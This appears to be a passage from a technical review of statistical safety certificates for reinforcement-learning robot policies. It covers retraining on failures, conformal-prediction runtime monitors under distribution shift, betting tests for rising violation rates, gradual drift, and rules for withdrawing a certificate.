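The published averages imply an approximate difference between the two counts. On Ant, after the first phase, the generous certificate's k was about 264 higher than the strict one's, although both came from the same 1,000 rollouts. This difference accounts for 0.26 of the 0.30 gap, and the larger margin accounts for the other 0.04. With a million rollouts and the same proportions, the gap would still be 0.26. After the second phase, the difference in k fell to about 76 on Ant, and from about 243 to 42 on CartPole.

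It is unclear what the generous certificate counts. If its optimization problem is taken literally, every safe rollout violates the constraint. On Ant, that would make k at least 923 and ε₂ greater than 1, but the published ε₂ is 0.41. The certificate may instead count rollouts that pass through the strip, in which case the gap measures how often the agent enters the strip.

In the strict certificate, k appears to be the number of rollouts that broke the rule, as in PAS. If so, ε₁ is already an upper limit on the violation probability, subject to the problems with the formula. In that case, the second phase lowered the limit from 11% to 9% on Ant and from 21% to 10% on CartPole, and the improvement on Ant is much smaller than the change in the gap suggests.

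### Safer policies and different start states

The second phase of training can narrow the gap by making the policy safer, because a safer policy has a narrower interval even with the same amount of data. With ten violations in 1,000 rollouts instead of 130, the 99.9% interval is about 0.02 wide instead of 0.07. On Ant, the average reward also rose from 0.62 to 0.94, so the agent clearly behaved differently. Safer behaviour is better for a robot's users, but the narrower gap does not show that the method reduces uncertainty about a policy that stays the same.

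The start states may also have changed. The second phase trains only from those that lead to the strip, and Prashant and Easwaran do not say whether they returned to the original start states to compute the second pair of bounds. Suppose 40% of the wheeled robot's start states lead to the strip, and 3,000 clean rollouts after retraining all began from those states. The 0.1% limit would apply only to them. The new policy would be untested from the other 60%, where retraining could have made it worse. Without further assumptions, the limit for the original mix of start states would be about 60%.

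The same problem can arise in the first phase. The method assumes that every start state is safe, and Prashant and Easwaran suggest removing any that turn out to be unsafe. Removing them lowers the measured violation rate even if the policy does not improve, and the resulting bound does not cover the removed states.

The experiments also do not test the claim that shifts between training and deployment keep bounds loose in practice. The proofs assume no shift, and the published results include no test with altered physics or a new set of start states. To test the claim, researchers could certify the policies before and after the second phase, run both in a changed environment, and compare the new violation rates with the original bounds.

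### Retraining on failures and testing afresh

Engineers can also train directly on the cases where the policy failed. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, search for failures with an algorithm that uses earlier results to choose the next case, then refine the policy to better satisfy the safety rule. Such a search can find rare failures in far fewer runs than random testing. But because the search targets failures, the share of its runs that fail is a poor estimate of the violation probability.

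*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) combines retraining on failures with random testing. The method builds on *SMC-ES* (2026), which introduced the basic cycle of training and verification. It first trains a policy on a limited set of scenarios, each consisting of a start state and a sequence of disturbances, until the policy is safe in all of them. It then tests the policy on new scenarios drawn at random. If the policy fails any of them, the failed scenarios join the training set and training resumes. The retrained policy has to pass a completely new test.

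Both the permitted violation probability and the permitted error probability are 1%. A policy passes if it has no failures in 459 new scenarios, the number given by the clean-sample formula. A scenario also counts as a failure if the reward falls below a set level, so a policy can't pass by avoiding danger and doing nothing useful.

Suppose the wheeled robot fails in 20 rare situations, each of which occurs in 0.01% of rollouts, for a total violation probability of 0.2%. A test of 3,000 rollouts reveals five of them, and the engineers retrain the robot until it handles those five, which lowers its violation probability to 0.15%. If they repeat the test with the same 3,000 start states and disturbances, the robot will pass, because it has learned to handle every failure in that set. The clean-sample formula would give a limit of 0.1%, below the actual 0.15%. With 3,000 new rollouts, the robot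 would have about a 1% chance of passing.

The formula assumes that the policy does not depend on the test sample, so a policy trained on the old sample must be tested on a new one drawn after training. Engineers can therefore train on any situations, including the strip between two certificates, as long as they then freeze the policy and test it on new rollouts from the conditions they want to certify.

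Curcio and colleagues' 99% confidence applies to a single test, so repeated tests still need a shared error budget like Dejavu's. If the engineers divided the 1% error allowance among the tests in the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the tenth test would need 926 clean scenarios instead of 459.

After a policy passes, the method enlarges the region of possible start states and repeats the process. If it can't find a policy that passes, it returns to the last one that did and tries enlarging the region in another direction. Curcio and colleagues began with regions certified by mathematical proof for a simple linear controller. The final regions were 6.14 times as large for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If these figures are ratios of volume, both correspond to an average increase of about 57% per dimension, because the cart-pole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's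 has twelve.

In the enlarged regions, four policies trained with other reinforcement learning methods violated the safety rules in 7–20% of cart-pole scenarios and 15–54% of quadrotor scenarios. The new method's policies had no violations. Because they were accepted only if they had none, the result supports a 1% limit on the violation probability but doesn't show that the probability is zero.

Curcio and colleagues then ran their policies on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. Without the fan, a policy trained with noise in its observations and actions brought the cart to rest in less than two seconds, while the policy trained without noise took 14 to 19 seconds. With the fan on, both trained policies flew the quadrotor round its course, but the linear controller failed to do so.

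Policies from the first stage of training, which had passed verification only in the smaller region, did worse. One of the two cart-pole policies failed to stabilize, and both quadrotor policies failed in a detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving a policy from simulation to reality. But the later policies had also trained longer and on more varied scenarios, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the region's size from that of the extra training. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) has since applied the same training and verification method to very small neural networks.

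The 1% limit does not apply to the hardware trials, because the simulator's distribution did not include the fan or the differences between the simulated and real machines.

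## Checking for shift after deployment

An operator can look for signs that a certificate no longer applies by using a monitor during a run to predict whether the robot is about to break the rule. A statistical test on the results of many runs can also show that conditions have changed or that the violation rate has passed its limit.

### Conformal prediction

Suppose a program watches the first ten steps of each run and predicts how close the robot will come to the hazard zone in the other ten. The engineers try the program on recorded test runs and note by how much it overestimated the clearance in each. Conformal prediction turns these past errors into a threshold that a new error exceeds with probability at most δ. If the engineers sort K past errors from smallest to largest, the threshold is the one at position

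(K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

This works because a new run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. With 3,000 runs and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 2,851st smallest error. If that error is 8 cm and the program predicts 20 cm of clearance, the monitor reports at least 12 cm. The robot stops if the reported clearance falls to zero.

The 5% is an average over all runs. At most 5% of runs would enter the zone after the monitor had reported a positive clearance, but those runs could all start in the same corridor.

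Robust conformal prediction (Cauchois et al.) raises the threshold to allow for a stated divergence between test and deployment conditions. For an allowed total variation distance TV, the position becomes (K + 1)(1 − δ + TV), again rounded up. The table applies this to the robot's monitor with δ = 5%.

| Allowed total variation | Fewest calibration runs | Threshold with 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
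| 0 | 19 | 2,851st smallest error |
| 1% | 24 | 2,881st |
| 4% | 99 | 2,971st |
| 4.9% | 999 | 2,998th |
| 5% | no number is enough | infinite |

In the last row, the shift alone could push 5% of runs above any finite threshold. The threshold would then be correct only if no run under test conditions ever exceeded it, which no finite sample can establish. With an infinite threshold, the monitor would stop the robot in every run. A monitor allowed to miss only one run in 1,000 has the same problem at a shift of 0.1%.

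### Runtime verification of aircraft, arms and drones

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Each trajectory gets a score that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and increases with the safety margin.

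The direct algorithm predicts this score and subtracts a robust conformal threshold. If the result is positive, the trajectory will satisfy the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ, on average over runs. The indirect algorithm bounds every elementary condition at every future time step and combines the bounds. It is more conservative, but it shows which condition might fail and when. One variant of it bounds the error in the predicted state and assumes the worst state within that error, while the other bounds the error in each condition directly.

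An earlier version of the indirect algorithm divided δ equally among the predicted time steps. With δ = 20% and 13 steps, each step would get 1.5%, and any larger shift would make the threshold infinite. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by scaling the errors at different steps to a similar size and calibrating only the largest one in each trajectory.

Their first example is a simulated F-16 that must stay above 60 feet. They took one recorded flight and added random noise to the height, with a standard deviation of 3 feet at design time and 3.5 at run time. They estimated the resulting shift in the prediction errors at 14.2%. With 2,000 calibration trajectories and δ = 20%, allowing for this shift raises the threshold from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. In 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the direct algorithm reached its 80% target only with this allowance. The indirect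 variants reached it even without the allowance because they are more cautious.

The theorem assumes a limit on the shift between whole trajectories, which in this example is much larger than the shift in the prediction errors. With independent noise at 106 time steps, the trajectory shift is about 74%, and an allowance of that size would make the threshold infinite. The threshold was finite only because Zhao and colleagues measured the shift in the prediction errors, using 1,000 trajectories from each set of conditions. An operator with 1,000 trajectories from deployment could calibrate on them directly, without an allowance.

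They also simulated a Franka robot arm that picks up a box, moves it slowly past a human inspector and puts it down. At run time, the range of the box's starting positions moved by 1 cm in each of two directions. The estimated shift was 5.1% for the direct algorithm and 7.6% for the indirect one. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, the indirect variants exceeded the 80% target. But the data included only runs in which the arm placed the box successfully, so the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor predicts failed grasps.

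Here an operator could have calculated the shift in advance. Moving a 20 cm square range by 1 cm along both axes gives a total variation of 9.75%, and if nothing else differs, any prediction error changes by at most that amount.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended their method to teams of robots in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which simulated swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones. One drone had to avoid obstacles, reach a goal and stay in contact with an observer on the ground, if necessary through other drones. They lowered the reference speed from 6 at design time to 5.9 at run time. For a simpler requirement on one drone in a swarm of five, this small change produced an estimated shift of 17.2%, most of the 20% the method could tolerate. For the full requirement, the estimated shifts were 14.0% with 5 drones, 7.7% with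 7 and 14.5% with 10.

With five drones, the direct algorithm fell short of its 80% target without the allowance for shift, and the indirect variants exceeded the target. With ten drones, the direct algorithm took 0.09 seconds to check a trajectory, and the indirect variants took 0.19 and 7.8 seconds, not counting the time to predict the trajectory. The slowest variant may be too slow for a drone that has to react within a second.

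Zhao and colleagues say the size of the shift is often not known exactly and acts as a tuning parameter. If an operator chooses it by judgment, the 80% figure is conditional on that judgment.

### Testing for any change

A test over many runs can compare new inputs with a fixed reference set of old ones. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) give each input a score, such as a classifier's confidence, and rank it among the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, the ranks average about one half. A betting test of the kind used for real trials gains wealth when the ranks are consistently too high or too low. Earlier methods ranked new inputs against previous deployment data as well as the reference set, so shifted inputs gradually came to look normal.

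The test subtracts a penalty from every bet because the reference set is a sample. With 3,000 reference inputs and a simple 95% error band, the average rank must move by more than 2.5 percentage points before the bets can grow in expectation. The test can also miss a change that doesn't move the average rank, such as start positions that spread equally in both directions.

The operator has to decide how to limit false alarms. CUSUM, a method from 1954, controls the average time until a false alarm. If that average is 10,000 runs and the robot makes 500 runs a day, a false alarm will stop it about every 20 days. Liu and colleagues instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They prove that the delay in detecting a shift must then grow with the logarithm of the number of normal inputs before the shift. On synthetic data and corrupted photographs, their test detected shifts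 two to five times faster than earlier betting tests when 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs preceded the shift.

How much a change alters the robot's inputs doesn't determine how dangerous the change is. If the customer repaints the walls, the robot's camera images change but its violation rate may not. Newly waxed concrete may look the same as before but be much more slippery. *WATCH* (2025) presents a method that tries to separate such cases. The method adapts to mild changes in the inputs, raises an alarm for harmful ones, and diagnoses whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the inputs have moved outside the known range.

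### Testing whether the violation rate has passed its limit

The operator can also test the certified limit directly by counting violations. At the robot's limit of 0.1%, 1,000 episodes contain one violation on average, and at 0.3% they contain three, so the two rates are hard to distinguish with that many episodes. An alarm set at four violations would go off about 2% of the time if the rate were at the limit, and only 35% of the time if it were 0.3%. With 4,000 episodes and an alarm at eight violations, the false-alarm rate is about 5% and the chance of detecting the higher rate is about 91%.

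A betting test doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of episodes. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check whether the current risk exceeds its limit, with at most a δ chance of ever raising a false alarm.

For the robot, the best fixed stake for detecting a violation rate of 0.3% triples the wealth after each violation and reduces it by 0.2% after each clean episode. With δ = 5%, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20. The table gives the average delay before the alarm if the rate is already too high when the test begins.

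| True violation rate | Average episodes before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | over 17,000 |
| 0.3% | about 2,600 |
| 1% | about 400 |
| 5% | about 60 |

A later shift takes longer to detect because the test loses wealth during clean episodes. After 10,000 of them, the wealth would be about two billionths, and if the rate then rose to 0.3%, it would take about 15,000 more episodes to return to 1. Timans and colleagues reduce this loss by betting nothing while the average of past losses is below the limit. They can also base the stake on recent observations only, which adjusts it faster but less reliably. Liu and colleagues reserve part of the wealth for each possible start of a shift.

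Timans and colleagues tested their method on mislabelled outliers among images, satellite photographs that changed over the years, and a naval turbine that wore out. A running average of the losses followed the true risk closely but raised many false alarms. The tests with a guarantee raised alarms later, and the new method was the fastest of these tests. The risk limit was 10% in all the experiments, a hundred times the robot's limit, so the delays would be much longer for the robot.

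Checking each outcome may also be expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many predicted ones, much as SureSim combines real and simulated trials. Its monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average risk since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. At each time step, the monitor received one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones.

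| Task | Risk passes its limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The predicted labels shortened the delay by 30 to 40 steps, but most of it remained. A method that used only unlabelled images never raised an alarm during the image test. On the language-model task, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. Alarms also came earlier with a better labelling model, on average at step 509 with the smallest model and step 450 with the largest.

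Zhang and colleagues chose the average since deployment because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, but earlier safe episodes can keep that average low after violations become more frequent. If the robot violates the rule in 0.02% of its first 10,000 episodes and in 0.3% afterwards, the average takes another 4,000 episodes, and about 12 more violations, to reach 0.1%. A test of the current rate suits a safety limit better.

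An agent can be unsafe even when these tests raise no alarm. Their guarantees limit false alarms, and a small rise can go undetected for thousands of episodes.

### Gradual drift

Tyres wear and traffic gets heavier over weeks, so an operator might want to raise the violation bound a little at a time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a lemma for this. The context is whatever determines the transition kernel at a given time, such as floor friction or traffic density. If the violation probability was at most α in the old context, then in the new one it is at most

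α + L × (distance between the two contexts),

where L is the most that one unit of change in context can add. Suppose the robot's tyres lose 0.01 of their friction coefficient each week and L is 0.05 percentage points per 0.01. The limit would then rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in four weeks.

L is hard to find because the paper gives a short proof sketch but no value for L and no way to estimate it. The lemma concerns the probability of being in an unsafe state at a given time, whereas the robot's certificate covers a whole episode, over which small shifts in the transitions add up.

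In Tomashevskiy's method, the context is also a list of numbers that a neural network learns from recent transitions. These numbers have no physical unit. If two conditions with different violation rates get the same numbers, the distance between them is zero and no finite L makes the lemma true. The network learns to predict the next state, so it could easily fail to encode a rare kind of slip.

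A physical quantity such as friction is a better choice. Engineers can then measure violation rates at several friction levels, but the steepest measured slope only estimates a lower limit on L, because the rate may change faster between levels. Estimating the difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would also take about 46,000 rollouts at each level. In practice, engineers therefore have to assume a value for L unless they can derive it from known physics.

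The working method replaces L with a recovery threshold. This threshold is a high quantile of the sizes of past shifts after which the agent's violation rate fell below a tolerated level. When the forecast change in context exceeds the threshold, a safety filter becomes stricter and replaces risky actions with safer ones. The threshold is calculated only from shifts from which the agent recovered, so an agent that recovered from just half of all shifts, whatever their size, could have the same threshold as one that always recovered.

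Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated motorway merge where traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step. Over the 1,000 steps after a change, the violation rate was 6.9% for the standard agent and 4.4% for the full method. Each 1,000-step window contained hundreds of further changes, so the result is weak evidence about recovery from a single one. Tomashevskiy also didn't compare the method with a safety filter of constant strictness, so it is unclear how much the forecasts contributed.

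### Withdrawing and replacing a certificate

Before deployment, the operator should record everything the certificate depends on: the exact version of the policy, the safety rule, the 20-step horizon, the start states and their frequencies, and the range of physical conditions covered. CORE-RL's grid of mass and friction settings is an example of such a record. The operator should also record the full path of every test run, because engineers may need it later.

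During deployment, the robot should log its start state, the length of each episode, any violation, and physical measurements such as wheel slip and command delay. It should also log every emergency stop, because the violation count alone may miss a rising danger. For example, if a monitor halts the robot 5 cm from the hazard zone, no violation occurs. Counting these stops as violations overstates the violation rate but keeps the test cautious.

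Some events, such as a policy update, a longer episode or a floor outside the recorded range, should end the certificate immediately, without a statistical test. An alarm from the violation test should also end it immediately. With the stake described above, three violations in the first 100 episodes are enough to trigger this alarm. An alarm for changed inputs is weaker evidence of danger, so the operator might slow the robot down and look for the cause. If the two tests share a 5% false-alarm allowance equally, each must reach a wealth of 40 instead of 20. At a violation rate of 0.3%, this delays the violation alarm by about 500 episodes.

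After withdrawal, the robot should switch to a fallback the engineers have tested separately, such as stopping or handing control to a person. The type of change determines what the engineers must sample again.

| What changed | What the old runs still support | What to sample |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | A weighted limit, if the action probabilities of both policies are known | Rollouts of the new policy, after training has ended |
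| Only the mix of start states | A separate limit for each kind of start state | Start states with few or no old runs |
| The floor or other physics | No limit, unless the size of the change is known | A full set of rollouts under the new conditions |
| A longer horizon | The limit for the first 20 steps, if the policy acts the same in them | Rollouts of the full new length |
| The safety rule | A new limit, if the old paths show whether each run breaks the new rule | Nothing, if the engineers did not choose the rule to fit those paths |

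Certifying a 0.1% violation limit on a new floor again requires about 3,000 rollouts without a violation. The engineers can mark the hazard zone with tape and remove the hazard itself, provided the robot can't detect the difference. They must count every violation, even those they believe were false alarms, and split one error allowance among all the robot's certificates, as Dejavu does.
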